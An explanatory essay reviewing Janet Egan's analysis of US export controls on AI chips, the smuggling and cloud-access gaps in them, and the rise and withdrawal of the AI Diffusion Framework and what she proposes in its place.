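# Janet Egan on AI chip export controls and the AI Diffusion Framework

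## Why Egan thinks chips are worth controlling, and how the 2022–2024 rules fared

Janet Egan studies AI policy at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, where she is a senior fellow and helps to run the programme on technology and national security as its deputy director. Her Just Security author profile, *Janet Egan*, lists earlier roles in Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, where she worked on 5G network security, sat on a critical technologies task force and became the first director of policy in the Office of Supply Chain Resilience. At CNAS she writes mainly about compute, the computing power that developers use to train, improve and run AI models, which comes from specialised chips in data centres.

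The United States limits other countries' access to advanced chips through export controls, which ban firms from sending listed goods or technology abroad or require them to get a government licence first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. China is the main target of the controls on AI chips. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), a submission to BIS that cites research by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald as its authors' own, lists the uses BIS hopes to prevent: military planning and logistics, high-tech surveillance, the design of weapons of mass destruction, and advanced weapons such as autonomous combat systems.

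In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) argued that chips are the right thing to control and assessed how well Washington had controlled them. By then BIS had issued three main rounds of rules against China, the second and third partly to fix the round before.

### The rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

In October 2022 BIS cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and from the design software, manufacturing equipment and equipment parts that Chinese firms would need to make such chips themselves. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from CSIS, another Washington think tank, explains that BIS defined a controlled chip by both its total processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that exchanged data at 400 and 300 gigabytes per second,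 below the limit of 600. Both were still powerful, and Nvidia could lawfully sell them to China.

The October 2023 round closed that gap. BIS dropped the test of interconnect speed and extended the rule to some chips with a processing-power score as low as 1,600, down from 4,800. It also added a test of performance density, which divides processing power by chip area and so catches small, efficient designs. Chinese firms had also been free to buy chips through subsidiaries and partners abroad, so BIS extended the restrictions to 43 more countries. Controlling the A800 and H800 had taken a year, but Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that if Nvidia redesigned a chip to get around the new limits, she would control it "the very next day".

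Both rounds had concentrated on processors and overlooked memory. Even a fast processor does no useful work while it waits for data, so AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build by stacking memory layers next to the processor. According to CSIS, HBM raises the data rate more than 130-fold, from 25 gigabytes per second to 3.35 terabytes per second. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in quantity. In December 2024 BIS banned sales to China of all but the older grades. Companies had also been able to supply Chinese plants lawfully with chipmaking equipment from foreign factories, so BIS claimed authority over equipment made outside the United States with American technology. It also added 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List, its register of organisations that others may supply only under licence.

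Under all three rounds of controls, a Chinese firm that could not import a controlled chip could still rent time on one from a cloud provider. Egan addressed this while she was a master's student at Harvard, in a comment to BIS written with the compute researcher Lennart Heim, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023). They advised against a blanket ban on remote access. They reasoned that nobody can see who uses an exported chip or for what, whereas a cloud provider already meters each customer's use for billing and can cut the customer off at any time. A ban, they argued, would also push Chinese demand towards less regulated providers and give Beijing another reason to build its own industry. They proposed instead that providers verify the identity of very large customers and refuse those on the Entity List. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown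 University, also opposed controls on American providers in its *comment on advanced computing chips rule*. It said the October 2023 rule already covered the most worrying case, data centres that Chinese cloud companies run outside China.

### The argument from compute

Egan starts from "scaling laws", the finding that a model's performance improves predictably with the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. AI companies have acted on this finding, and the compute used to train notable models has doubled roughly every five and a half months. Her high-end example is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025 after training it with about 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations on a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia processors. She expects the biggest advances to come from whoever has the most compute, "as long as scaling laws hold".

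Training is only part of the demand for chips. Serving each additional user or running another copy of a model also takes chips, and reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, need more compute the longer they work. Research takes chips too, because laboratories run experiments to learn which ideas improve a model and can use existing models to generate training data for new ones. According to Egan, an early lead in compute reinforces itself because a company gives its best model to its own staff first, and the model helps them design the next one. By contrast, she says, universities have the talent but cannot compete at the frontier because they lack chips.

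Egan grants that algorithms and data matter too, but they are easy to copy. A method can spread through a published paper, an employee who changes jobs, or distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that very few firms can make. Egan says that Nvidia holds about 90 percent of the market for data-centre AI processors, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced production.

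She concludes from this that compute is, for the US government, "one of its best levers available." The qualifier "one of" is justified, because much of the narrow supply chain lies outside the United States. Egan names Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as holding essential links, and accepts that the controls work only while these governments cooperate. The argument also depends on its opening premise staying true. If a rival can make up for missing chips with cleverer methods, a government may control the chip supply perfectly and gain little.

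### DeepSeek-R1 and the later evidence

That possibility became a public controversy in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. R1 came out a little over four months after o1 and needed much less compute than comparable Western models.

Egan replied that R1 fitted a known trend. Better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach any given level of capability about every eight months, while reaching a new level takes more and more compute. At her rates, the compute needed to match today's best model falls to an eighth over two years. In that time the largest training runs, which double in size every five and a half months, become about twenty times bigger. A follower with a fixed stock of chips can therefore reach today's frontier and still be further behind the new one.

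This arithmetic explains why imitation in general takes less compute better than it explains R1. Four months is half of one halving period, which would reduce the compute required by only about 30 percent. Her other explanations must account for most of the reduction. These are that repeating a known success is easier than achieving it first, and that DeepSeek, as many believe, drew on OpenAI's know-how through distillation or conversations at Silicon Valley parties. Chip controls do not stop either of these. Her best evidence that the controls still hurt comes from DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

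A year later, Chatham House's commentary *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) raised a broader form of the objection, arguing that American policy relies on an outdated, hardware-centred view of AI. It argues that smugglers evade the rules, that developers gain more and more from efficient algorithms and model design, and that countries benefit from using AI widely, for which small models are often enough. It credits DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data. But generating synthetic data takes compute, as Egan had noted, and the commentary concedes that the controls do limit Chinese companies' computing resources. It also recommends thresholds on compute and checks on who rents it. Its disagreement with Egan is largely about how much export controls can achieve on their own.

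In July 2025 Egan wrote that the gap between American and Chinese capabilities should widen if technical trends held and the controls increasingly hindered China. The law and policy site Lawfare argued in 2026 that the gap had narrowed. It reported that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download, had gone from under 2 percent of traffic on the model-routing platform OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among its top models. Usage also reflects price and openness, so the figure measures the technical gap only loosely. The US government also relaxed some of its chip controls in the meantime, so one of Egan's two conditions was not fully met. Still, this evidence does not show the widening she expected.

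In December 2026, Anthropic, a leading American AI company, supplied the most direct evidence on her opening premise. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many recent gains in capability came from better algorithms and not only from more compute, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Grok 4 had taken more than six times that amount a year earlier. The disclosure also makes Egan's early work look dated, since she and Heim had endorsed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 as the threshold for identifying the next generation of risky models. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, read the disclosure as very bad news for any scheme that relies on monitoring compute. Another user,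 Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" does not mean all, and that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more.

According to IT之家, McCandlish also stressed that compute remains an important basis for AI research and development, which restores some of the support that Egan's case loses on training runs. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, examined an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that AI itself accounts for 80 percent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. He reduced the share to below half by accounting for the extra chips that the company would have bought to test its researchers' additional ideas. One formula he uses makes progress in software proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so a laboratory with the same labour as a rival but ten times the compute would advance about 2.8 times as fast. The exponents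 are assumptions, though Tadepalli says that his main result does not depend on them. If Tadepalli is right, algorithms are less of a substitute for chips than they appear, because discovering them takes chips. In that case, a country's total stock of chips matters more than the size of any single training run.

### What got through, and what the controls still cost China

Egan called the controls "porous" in July 2025, nearly three years after the first round, when she could see their results. Her 2023 comment with Heim had addressed the cloud gap, not the controls in general.

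The earliest failure was in the drafting of the rules, which let Nvidia legally sell China chips designed to fall below the limits. Chinese firms stockpiled these chips between October 2022 and October 2023. Nvidia's sales in China that year came to more than $9 billion, only part of which was from the redesigned chips.

Egan cites an estimate that about 140,000 AI processors were smuggled into China in 2024. The figure comes from Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from cases journalists had uncovered. It is the median of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and Egan quotes it without the range, which makes the quantity sound better known than it is. As a cross-check, Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The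 sellers' own stock figures implied roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, though the pair call these data patchy and probably unreliable. It still seems safe to say that the trade is large. *Secure Line Readout* (2026), from FDD Action, a group that campaigns for tighter controls, cites a recent US indictment over more than $2.5 billion worth of diverted Nvidia servers.

Egan is most worried by a case in which Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, used a shell company to obtain more than 2.9 million advanced chips from the manufacturer TSMC. That is about twenty times the estimated number of smuggled processors, though the two counts are not quite comparable because Huawei can package several of these chips into a single, more powerful product. The case shows that one manufacturer's poor checks on a customer can seriously undermine export controls.

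BIS had $57 million for export enforcement in fiscal year 2024. Egan compares that budget with three smuggled shipments that reporters had traced, worth $103 million, $120 million and $230 million. Grunewald and Fist add that the agency had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly two Mandarin speakers on its staff.

Egan nevertheless denies that the failures make the controls irrelevant. She writes that the controls still impose a "differential cost" on China, a point she credits to Heim. The idea is that even an imperfect control can be useful. An American company can openly order as many chips as its budget allows, while a Chinese competitor has to find a broker, settle for a weaker legal chip or do without, and so makes less progress than it otherwise would.

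The evidence that the rules limited how many chips China got is stronger than the evidence that they raised prices. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 were not much more expensive than chips bought legally in the United States, and that they arrived within weeks. A buyer who wanted a few thousand seems to have had little trouble getting them. But for the industry as a whole, smuggling was a poor replacement for an open market, supplying only about 10 percent of the training compute that China acquired that year by their median estimate. Chinese developers clearly wanted more American hardware, since only two of the 22 notable models developed wholly in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips.

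Controls that leak at the rate Egan describes can hold back a company like DeepSeek, but they can do much less about a military laboratory with a narrow task, which is a more awkward problem for the policy. Training a frontier model takes thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips, according to CNAS's 2024 comments, but a specialised model that classifies images or steers a robot may need only tens or hundreds.

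## The AI Diffusion Framework and Egan's verdict on it

Since October 2023, BIS had required licences for chip sales to places such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to stop Chinese companies from buying or renting chips through third countries. Officials had to negotiate the large cases one by one, and the Emirati company G42 spent months negotiating its terms. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), G42 got access to Nvidia chips in exchange for divesting from Chinese firms, removing its Huawei equipment and taking Microsoft as a partner. The Biden administration wanted a standard procedure to replace these individual deals.

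On 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to office, BIS published that procedure as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Exporters would now need a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world unless one of many exceptions applied, and those exceptions determined most of the rule's practical effect.

### Three tiers of countries

BIS put 18 allies in the top tier, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. It chose countries that already policed the re-export of sensitive technology and whose companies it expected to use AI in ways that served American interests. Companies from these countries could import as many chips as they liked after certifying that they would not pass them on. BIS kept its existing strict rules for the bottom tier, which consisted of China, Russia and other countries under a US arms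 embargo. Every other country fell into the middle tier, which grouped India, Israel and Switzerland with Yemen.

BIS set the middle tier's caps in total processing performance (TPP), the processing-power score it had used to define a controlled chip. An order's TPP is the sum of the scores of all its chips. Harithas (2025), in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, converted the caps into Nvidia H100s, which score about 15,830 each.

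| How a middle-tier buyer could get chips | Limit in TPP | In H100s | Used up the national cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,699 | No |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country, 2025–2027 | 49,901 | Yes |
| Validated status for the company | 5,064 million per company per country by 2027 | 319,874 | No |

Suppose a company in Poland had wanted 5,000 H100s in 2025. It could have bought 1,699 directly from an exporter without a licence, by certifying that it had not yet used its allowance for the year. BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) tied the allowance to the ultimate parent company, so ordering through several subsidiaries would not have increased it. The other 3,301 chips would have needed a licence. They total about 52 million TPP, or 6.6 percent of Poland's cap. BIS would normally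 have approved the sale if it fit within what remained of the cap, and would have refused it otherwise. The company could have avoided licences altogether by spreading its order over three calendar years, because the allowance renewed each year and would have covered 5,097 chips in that time.

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that chips below the controlled performance level, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count. A government could also double its national cap by giving Washington assurances about how it would protect the chips.

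A company that wanted many more chips could apply to become a "validated end user". It had to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting, and disclose its business with Chinese military and government bodies. In return it received its own allocation, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and rising after that. BIS estimated how large a cluster a developer would need to train the most advanced model, and set the allocations about twelve months behind that estimate.

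Harithas objected that the caps were less generous than they looked, since 50,000 H100s are worth only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s. This conversion does not change the total computing power, because each newer chip does more work. But the national cap was fixed through 2027 while the largest clusters kept growing, so a country at its cap would have fallen steadily further behind. The allocation for a validated company grew eightfold over the same period, so the security standards mattered more than the cap for anyone with large ambitions.

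### American cloud companies, model weights and remote access

Companies from the top tier could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere outside the bottom tier. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power within the top tier and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A US cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed up to 500,000 abroad, with at most 250,000 outside the top tier and at most 70,000 in a country such as Poland. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that these chips did not count against the host country's cap, so one American company could have installed more computing power in Poland than all the Polish buyers who relied on ordinary licences combined.

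The Framework was also the first American attempt to control the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and more easily remove its safeguards. BIS required a licence to export the weights of closed models, those with unpublished weights, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. No publicly known model had reached that level in January 2025, though by outside estimates Grok 4 passed it that July. BIS exempted all published weights, along with any closed model less capable than the best published one, because there would be little reason to steal a model weaker than one available to download. Developers from the top tier could still store their weights in most of the world if they met security conditions.

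BIS dealt with remote access through the same control on weights. When a cloud provider trains a model for a foreign customer and hands over the result, it exports the weights. BIS warned American providers that training a model above the threshold for a company from outside the top tier was a "red flag", and that they should ask whether the customer meant to take the weights abroad. Buyers in allied countries had to certify that they would not rent anyone from outside the top tier enough computing power to train such a model. Chinese customers could still use cloud providers for smaller jobs, much as Heim and Egan had recommended in 2023.

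Egan later wrote that the Framework closed a well-known loophole by requiring companies to stop Chinese actors from training frontier models through the cloud. That fairly summarizes the intention, but the provision for American providers imposed a duty to inquire, not a flat ban, and covered only the very largest training runs. Heim was more cautious at the time, saying that the rule governed remote access "only a tiny bit".

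### Egan's judgement between January and July 2025

Heim made that remark on 15 January, when he and Egan discussed the two-day-old rule on Kevin Frazier's Lawfare podcast *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The rule's openness struck Egan most, because the US government had published its criteria and numbers. She said governments usually make national security decisions in a "black box", and gave the example of foreign investment screening, where companies apply and receive decisions without learning the reasoning. She expected the rule to speed up many sales in the near term and to leave the vast majority of companies and countries unaffected at first.

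She was also "quite sympathetic" to critics who said the rule eroded trust in the United States as a country that follows free-market rules. But she doubted that this would hurt the country much in AI chips. The supply chain is so narrow, and so expensive to copy, that she did not expect any country to pay for an alternative. She compared the situation to that of critical minerals, where the United States and its partners had complained for eight or nine years about their dependence on China without diversifying their supply very much. She thought the damage would show up in other areas of technology.

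Heim argued that most countries had never planned to build a cluster of 100,000 chips, so the caps would not constrain them. Egan objected that "the perception matters," because Washington was publicly telling sovereign countries that it would determine the future of AI. The openness she had praised therefore added to the offence, since governments that control a supply chain normally use that power in private. She also worried about enforcement, because BIS was reportedly already short of money and the rule had immensely widened its job.

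In April she and her CNAS colleague Spencer Michaels sent BIS a formal comment, *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025). They endorsed the Framework's core national security objectives and wrote that, despite its risks, it could help preserve American leadership at a critical time. They warned that "even short pauses in controls" could set off a rush of stockpiling and smuggling. The fear was reasonable because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips before the October 2023 rules. Egan and Michaels also asked the administration to write only rules it could enforce, and to offer partners something attractive alongside the restrictions. They were open to changing the rule and would have kept cap-like limits mainly for countries able to overtake the United States, such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

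By the time Egan published her July report, the administration had withdrawn the Framework. She called its strategic goals "fundamentally sound" but its implementation "problematic". She thought it was too restrictive and too unilateral, and that Washington had imposed it on its partners without properly consulting them. She now wanted Washington to shift from global restriction towards supplying American AI abroad under security conditions.

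Much of this is a change of emphasis. She supported the same aims in all three statements, and she complained about offended partners and weak enforcement from the start. In April she was defending an existing rule because removing it would leave a sudden gap, whereas by July the rule was gone and she wanted to propose a replacement. She did change her mind about how lost trust would affect the AI supply chain. In January she thought it was "probably not going to be that problematic", but in July she wrote that American restrictions were accelerating foreign efforts to secure independent AI infrastructure, and that discontented allies might move towards supply chains less subject to US direction.

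Her evidence for the new view is real but does not fully support it, and her January argument about chips holds up better than her July report suggests. She cites votes in the Dutch parliament for a national cloud under Dutch control, a European plan to raise the equivalent of $230 billion for AI computing centres, and efforts by Gulf states to build their own capacity. These projects could take business from American cloud companies. But a Dutch national cloud still needs chips, and she accepts in the same report that no alternative supply chain existed for the most advanced AI. The five countries she names as holding essential links in that chain were all in the top tier, so the caps did not apply to them. She also attributes the push for autonomy only partly to export controls, and partly to wider diplomatic changes.

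### Protests from abroad and from industry

Poland's deputy prime minister called his country's exclusion from the top tier "incomprehensible". Israel convened an emergency panel, and India signalled that it would object in Washington. The European Commission argued that selling chips to the EU was "an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk". It particularly objected to BIS putting ten member states in the top tier and seventeen in the middle one, because goods are supposed to move freely within the EU's single market.

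In January Egan had answered such complaints by distinguishing the rule's practical effect from the offence it caused. A Polish university or start-up could buy up to 1,699 H100s a year without asking permission, and she expected countries to move between the upper two tiers through bilateral deals. The weakness of this answer is that the rule contained no published route into the top tier, so a government could get its cap doubled but could not know how to have it removed. Heim said in the same interview that he would have liked clear conditions for joining.

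Harithas did not think that the small practical effect excused the insult. He wrote that telling a country it was never going to win is very different from telling it that "you are not allowed to try". He also disputed that the effect was small everywhere. Malaysia had 100 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2023 and was on course for about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, nearly half of it suited to the most advanced Nvidia chips. But BIS was worried about remote access, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027. Exempting Malaysia would therefore have left open one of the largest known channels for such access.

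Oracle, an American cloud company, objected that customers who could not get American chips would buy Chinese ones. It said BIS should have named the rule the "Export Control Framework for the Advancement of Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, and SMIC". Oracle had a strong interest in the matter because it planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over the rule's limit of 7 percent in one country.

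For the three years covered by the caps, the evidence was against Oracle's objection. In a database of some 800 notable AI models, about 250 of them with known hardware, Heim found two trained on Huawei's chips. He put Huawei's best chip at least four years behind Nvidia's. Carnegie found no sign that Huawei had equipped a data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and even Harithas, who disliked the rule, agreed that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term. Egan made a similar point in July, noting that TSMC in Taiwan had reportedly made large quantities of Huawei's leading chips. China was short of chips for its own use and had few to export. The objection gets stronger with time, as Egan acknowledged, because China was putting nearly $100 billion into its semiconductor industry through a single national fund.

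Harithas thought most people were missing the real danger, which was that a group of middle-tier countries might build a "Third Way", a set of AI systems good enough for most purposes and free of American control, rather than earn their way into the top tier or turn to China. In January, Egan did not address this possibility beyond her general doubt that anyone would pay for an alternative. By July she had largely accepted the argument, warning that overly broad controls could "spur neutral countries to invest in non-U.S. computing ecosystems".

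He also predicted that the rule would push countries towards open models. If a developer trained a powerful model on American chips, the weights came under American export law unless the developer published them. This legal incentive to publish was narrow, because it applied only above 10²⁶ operations, and few if any developers in the middle tier were close to that. The political attraction of free Chinese models was a more plausible incentive. Lawfare's figures for OpenRouter indicate that those models have spread, but the Framework's provisions can hardly be the reason, because BIS never enforced them. Egan had said in January that China already had every incentive to develop open models and that the rule would make little difference.

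### The case for keeping the rule, and its withdrawal

The Framework also had defenders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised its approach in the Wall Street Journal. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged the government to go ahead with it. In a comment to BIS in April 2025, Anthropic argued that export controls protected an American lead in computing power that was essential to national security. It proposed keeping the Framework, giving BIS more money for enforcement and letting middle-tier countries with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements with Washington.

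Anthropic also wanted to lower the limit on small orders, which it thought smugglers could exploit. Egan and Michaels disagreed, because they wanted small quantities to remain easy to buy so that people around the world would build on American technology. Anthropic had some reason for concern. About 80 front companies willing to sign a false certificate, buying 1,699 chips each, could have bought as many chips in a year as smugglers are thought to have taken into China in 2024. But BIS would have had the buyers' names, and a lower limit would have sent more harmless orders to an agency that was already struggling. Companies on both sides had a commercial interest in the rule. Nvidia, which lobbied hard against it, sells chips, while Anthropic needs large numbers of them and competes with other companies that do too.

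The Trump administration sided with the critics. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it was rescinding the Framework, saying it would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The last reason was close to Egan's criticism. But she and Michaels had asked for any revision to avoid a gap, and BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule while only promising a replacement, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The older controls on China and the licence requirements of 2023 stayed in force, so the gap mainly concerned middle-tier countries that had never needed a licence before.

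Egan also misjudged the politics. In January she suggested that publishing the rule would put the burden on its opponents to propose something better, but the administration withdrew it without waiting for an alternative.

BIS had promised to formalise the withdrawal with a notice in the Federal Register, but some of the Framework's wording remained in the regulations. In January 2026, BIS (2026) revised its policy on certain chip sales to China by amending a paragraph that the Framework had introduced. In August 2026, the copy of the export regulations on the trade website CustomsMobile still contained instructions for exporters selling to a country "subject to a per-country TPP allocation".

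## What Egan would put in the Framework's place

In the April 2025 CNAS comment, Egan and Spencer Michaels asked BIS to pursue five objectives whether it kept the Framework or rewrote it. They took four from the Framework: to treat compute as the key to AI leadership, to stop chip smuggling to China, to keep competitors from overtaking the United States while letting chips spread, and to stop adversaries from training frontier models through the cloud. They added a fifth, to develop American AI products and promote them abroad.

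In her July report, Egan developed the list into a strategy. It depends on distinguishing frontier compute, meaning clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, from the subfrontier compute that serves ordinary uses. Egan wants the United States and its closest allies to keep the frontier clusters, American companies to supply subfrontier compute to the rest of the world, and China to get neither. India's public AI programme, which planned to buy 10,000 processors, is clearly subfrontier, since xAI trained Grok 4 on twenty times as many.

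Egan wants America to supply other countries with compute early because they will find it hard to switch suppliers later. In May 2025 she told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that compute is "physical and sticky infrastructure". She also fears that Beijing would use the same advantage to put pressure on other countries. After the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 Peace Prize to the dissident Liu Xiaobo, China restricted imports of Norwegian salmon, whose share of Chinese salmon imports fell from about 90 percent to under 30 percent by 2013. Similar restrictions could do much more damage to a government that ran its critical systems on Chinese AI.

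### Enforcement and location verification

Egan first recommends enforcing the existing controls on China properly. BIS's licensing workload had doubled in a decade, and its staff still used computer systems from the early 2000s. She asks for more export control specialists and officials who would work full time with allied governments. The Netherlands and Japan matter most because they supply chipmaking equipment and materials. If they sold more to China, it could make more of its own chips, however well BIS policed Nvidia's exports. She would also seek firmer support from Germany, whose company Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines, and from South Korea, which makes high-bandwidth memory.

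She also wants to use location verification, which would let an exporter check that a chip is where the buyer said it would be. In one common proposal, a server at a known location sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that passed this test with a server in Abu Dhabi could not be in China. In July 2025, Egan thought the technology needed more development and testing before manufacturers built it into commercial chips, and she wanted DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to pay for the work.

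Members of Congress had already introduced a bill with a tighter timetable, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department at most a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member of the association, seems to have been less doubtful in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays a report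 in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

Egan wanted exporters to be able to check chips' locations in real time, and the bill may still produce much less than that. The department could choose signals from the chip, but it could also settle for site inspections or statements from the companies involved. Front companies already sign false statements. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, notes that the text calls for "periodic" inspections and does not require them to be unannounced, so a dishonest buyer could prepare for a visit.

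The act was not yet law in early December 2026, but its chances had improved. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) links the new interest in Congress to a spying scandal around Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. In November senators were considering the act and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three export-control bills, and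 that congressional leaders would publish the text within days.

### Chinese customers in the cloud

Location verification doesn't address remote access, because customers can rent chips without moving them. Egan told The Cipher Brief that remote access worried her more than smuggling did. In April she and Michaels had preferred to keep the Framework's controls on model weights, which restricted what a cloud provider could train for a foreign customer. If the administration dropped those controls, they wanted know-your-customer (KYC) rules for frontier-scale use as a condition of export licences. A provider that wanted a large shipment of chips would then have to establish who was renting them. The idea goes back to a 2023 paper in which Egan and Heim set out a KYC scheme for compute providers.

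Egan's model is the law that requires banks to know their customers so that they can spot money laundering. In May 2025 she said that even American cloud providers had no comparable duty to investigate their customers in depth, and that Washington would find it harder to trust such checks once another country was responsible for them. She had concluded from Huawei's use of a shell company to buy chips from TSMC that checks on paper achieve little.

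BIS chose a different and much broader control. Since 19 November 2026 a company has needed a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, which is about 758 H100s. BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts serving such customers. Operators who served them before the rule have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

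A cluster of 758 H100s is far below frontier scale. Even at theoretical peak speed, it would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for the Framework's provision on training for foreign customers. BIS has therefore gone far beyond the frontier-scale checks that Egan proposed, and part of the way towards the blanket restriction that she and Heim advised against in 2023. Because the rule applies worldwide, it partly addresses their fear that Chinese customers would move to less regulated providers, but it still gives Beijing more reason to build its own chips.

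The rule does not generally require exporters to identify customers. It applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, so careful companies will investigate who rents from the data centres they supply, but a well-hidden shell company may still go undetected. BIS also removed most of the Framework from the regulations, including the control on model weights that Egan and Michaels had wanted to keep. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is odd because BIS has to enforce it.

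A few days before BIS released the rule, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing capacity outside China because they feared the spying scandal would lead Washington to tighten the restrictions. That demand for remote access supports Egan's decision to treat the cloud as more than a side issue. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act, which according to Reuters would let the Commerce Department block Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips in rented data centres abroad.

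### The Emirati deal

The United Arab Emirates is the hardest test of Egan's strategy. In April 2025 she and Michaels asked for cap-like limits on it and Saudi Arabia. Both countries have money, energy and rulers who can override planning rules, whereas connecting a new data centre to the grid in Virginia takes four to seven years.

About two weeks later the Trump administration announced a deal with the Emirates that was larger than any such limit would have allowed. It included a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi and reportedly let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year through 2027. G42 would get 20 percent of them, and the rest would go to American companies building data centres there. For every facility G42 built at home, it would have to build an equivalent one in the United States.

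At 100,000 chips a year, G42 alone could have matched the number of processors in xAI's Grok 4 cluster within two years. The campus is even harder to reconcile with keeping frontier AI in America and allied countries. Egan cites a projection that training a leading model could take five gigawatts by 2030, which is the planned capacity of the whole campus.

She supported the partnership anyway, provided it included cybersecurity and physical security strong enough to stop the theft of AI models, KYC checks on cloud customers, and technical and other measures to keep the chips from reaching China. The Framework's security requirements could serve as a starting point. She had specific grounds to be suspicious of G42, which had given up its Chinese investments under its earlier deal with Microsoft but had reportedly passed them to a fund controlled by its own chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed,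 who is also the UAE's national security adviser. She expected the Emiratis to accept strict conditions because nobody else could sell them enough advanced chips. Asked whether the government could design and enforce sufficient guardrails, she told The Cipher Brief that it would be "very difficult but not impossible".

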